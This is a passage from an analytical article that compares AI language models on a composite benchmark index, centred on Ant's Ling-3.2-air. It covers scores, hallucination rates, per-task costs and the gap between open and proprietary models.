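Ling-3.2-air must therefore be about 8 points behind on the rest. Inkling 2 Small earns 13.7 points from FrontierCode, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience. Ling-3.2-air earns about 10.5 from those three and the two science tests combined, so it would be behind on the three even if all of its points came from them.

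(Inkling 2 Small also scored 56% on CritPt v2, but this is probably the result on all 70 questions. The index leaves out 30 that seven leading models always solved. If the 56% came from the remaining 40, it would add 5.6 points and leave almost nothing for GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench-Science.)

Ling-3.2-air's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is unknown. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. Inkling 2 Small answers 34 of every 100 questions correctly and about 18 wrongly, so its rate is 18 out of 66, or 27%. The earlier Inkling Small had a rate of 61%, and the improvement alone is worth 1.7 index points. Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions, as the new model gets only slightly more of them right.

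Hallucination could therefore explain up to 3.65 points of Ling-3.2-air's deficit. The model often made things up in the legal test, but that test supplied the source documents. AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. Knowledge could matter more, since larger models usually remember more facts and Inkling 2 Small has almost five times as many parameters.

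### Scores in late November 2026

These scores are from version 5.0.1 of the index, with each model at its highest listed setting. The parameter counts and some of the scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, a comparison of open-weight models.

| Model | Total parameters (active) | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Undisclosed | Closed | 64.8 |
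| GPT-6.2 Astra | Undisclosed | Closed | 62.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Undisclosed | Closed | 61.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Undisclosed | Closed | 59.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Open | 46.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Undisclosed | Closed | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion (16 billion) | Open | 32.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion (40 billion) | Open | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion (17 billion) | Open | 30.7 |
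| Ling-3.1-flash, October update | 560 billion (25 billion) | Open | 29.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion (52 billion) | Open | 26.1 |
| **Ling-3.2-air** | **124 billion (5.5 billion)** | **Open** | **23.4** |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion (all) | Open | 20 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion (12 billion) | Open | 13.6 |

Some scores have moved slightly since version 5 came out. On 27 October, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and Claude Haiku 5.5 had 36. Inkling 2 Small was closed when it appeared on 5 November. Thinking Machines promised in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) to release the weights the following week, after outside safety tests, and Artificial Analysis now lists the model as open.

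Scores also depend on how much a model reasons. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, scores 18.6 at low effort, 24.6 at medium and 36.5 at maximum. Ling-3.2-air is close to Haiku's medium-effort score but well below its maximum-effort score.

### Models of similar size and cost

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is the closest model to Ling-3.2-air in size. Before Ling-3.2-air came out, it led its size class, just ahead of Ling-3.0-flash-VL. Nemotron does roughly twice as much computation per token as Ling-3.2-air, yet scores ten points lower. Ling-3.2-air also beats some much larger open models, including Reflection's Beam 1.0, which has 501 billion parameters and scores 18.

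Two Qwen models make this lead look less secure. Qwen3.8-27B scores only three points lower than Ling-3.2-air and fits on a far cheaper GPU. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a mixture of experts with 180 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, so it falls just outside the size class. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gives it 320 on the Progress Index. Models with a Progress Index of 318 to 322 score about 29 or 30 on the main index where both results are known, so Flash-Next would probably beat Ling-3.2-air by about six points. It is worth trying alongside Ling-3.2-air for anyone with room for about 50 GB more of eight-bit weights.

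Ling-3.2-air would be cheaper to use than comparable models if its hosted price is similar to its predecessor's. Artificial Analysis, which blends input and output prices, puts the predecessor at $0.05 per million tokens, compared with $0.13 for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, $0.18 for Inkling 2 Small and $0.47 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen model is small but costs the most, probably because it is dense.

Prices per token can mislead because some models write much more than others. Inkling 2 Small writes about 150,000 tokens per index task, four times as many as the earlier Inkling Small, and costs $1.18 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task at maximum effort. If Ling-3.2-air used as many tokens as Inkling 2 Small and had its own predecessor's blended price, which is a little over a quarter of Inkling 2 Small's, it would cost around 33 cents per task. Its actual token use is unknown, so its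 real cost could be quite different.

### Ling-3.2-flash

Ling-3.2-flash, Ant's larger model of the same generation, has no known score on the index. The only test with results for both models is Vision2Web, where 杨's figure for Ling-3.2-flash is about five points higher than Ling-3.2-air's score. That is a small difference for a model with four and a half times as many parameters, both in total and active on each token. But Vision2Web tests rebuilding websites from pictures, which Ant specifically promotes, and the gap could be wider on other work.

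Ling-3.1-flash is the closest related model with an overall score. It is the same size as Ling-3.2-flash, and its October update scores six points higher than Ling-3.2-air. If Ling-3.2-flash scores at least as high as that update, Ling-3.2-air scores at least six points lower than Ling-3.2-flash but fits on two H200 GPUs.

### The gap between open and proprietary models

The size of this gap depends heavily on the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put it at 6 points in April, when GPT-5.5 led with 60 and two Chinese models had 54. On version 4.3 of the index, the gap was 3 points. The switch to version 5 widened it to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. The new tests revealed weaknesses that the old ones had not, such as on HLE-Diamond, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

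The 12-point gap understated how far open models trailed, because it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best model that people could download in October scored 32, which made the gap 26 points. TechNode reported the release of the Kimi weights on 5 November. By then Google had overtaken Claude Opus 5.5, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. The gap in late November was 18 points.

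*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, measures the gap in months between each leading open model and the first proprietary model to reach the same score. The delay was almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 this summer. These figures use older versions of the index, so they may also be too favourable to open models.

### How much weight to give the overall score

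The best argument for a composite score is that the developer does not choose its tests. The ten known comparisons with the predecessor that Ant published all show improvement. The index also includes tests that Ant did not highlight, and Ling-3.2-air evidently does worse on those. Artificial Analysis runs all the models itself and considers the index the most useful single measure for comparing them, though it accepts that the result may not apply to every use.

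The weights are a matter of judgement, and they affect the result. If AutomationBench-AA counted for 15% and AA-Briefcase for 5%, instead of the other way round, Ling-3.2-air would rise to 25.3 and Inkling 2 Small would fall to 30.2, narrowing the gap between them by a third. For a company that wants to automate its customer database, office software is at least as important as office projects.

The total score also doesn't show what a model is good at. In early November, Raschka calculated separate category scores for Mistral Large 4, which got 40.6 for knowledge work. Ling-3.2-air gets the same score by the same method, so the two look equally good at this kind of work, although Mistral's model is almost nine times as large and has a higher total. Raschka treats the index as a broad check on a new model and warns that it cannot show which design choice caused a difference. For instance,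 Ling-3.2-air's low average on the remaining tests could come from its size, its training or its attention layers.

The component scores are therefore more useful than the total for choosing a model. Ling-3.2-air is the better candidate for routine work across business software, where it leads Inkling 2 Small by 61% to 46%. Inkling 2 Small has the higher Elo rating for long projects that end in a report or presentation, and the difference in ratings implies that it should win about three out of four comparisons with Ling-3.2-air.
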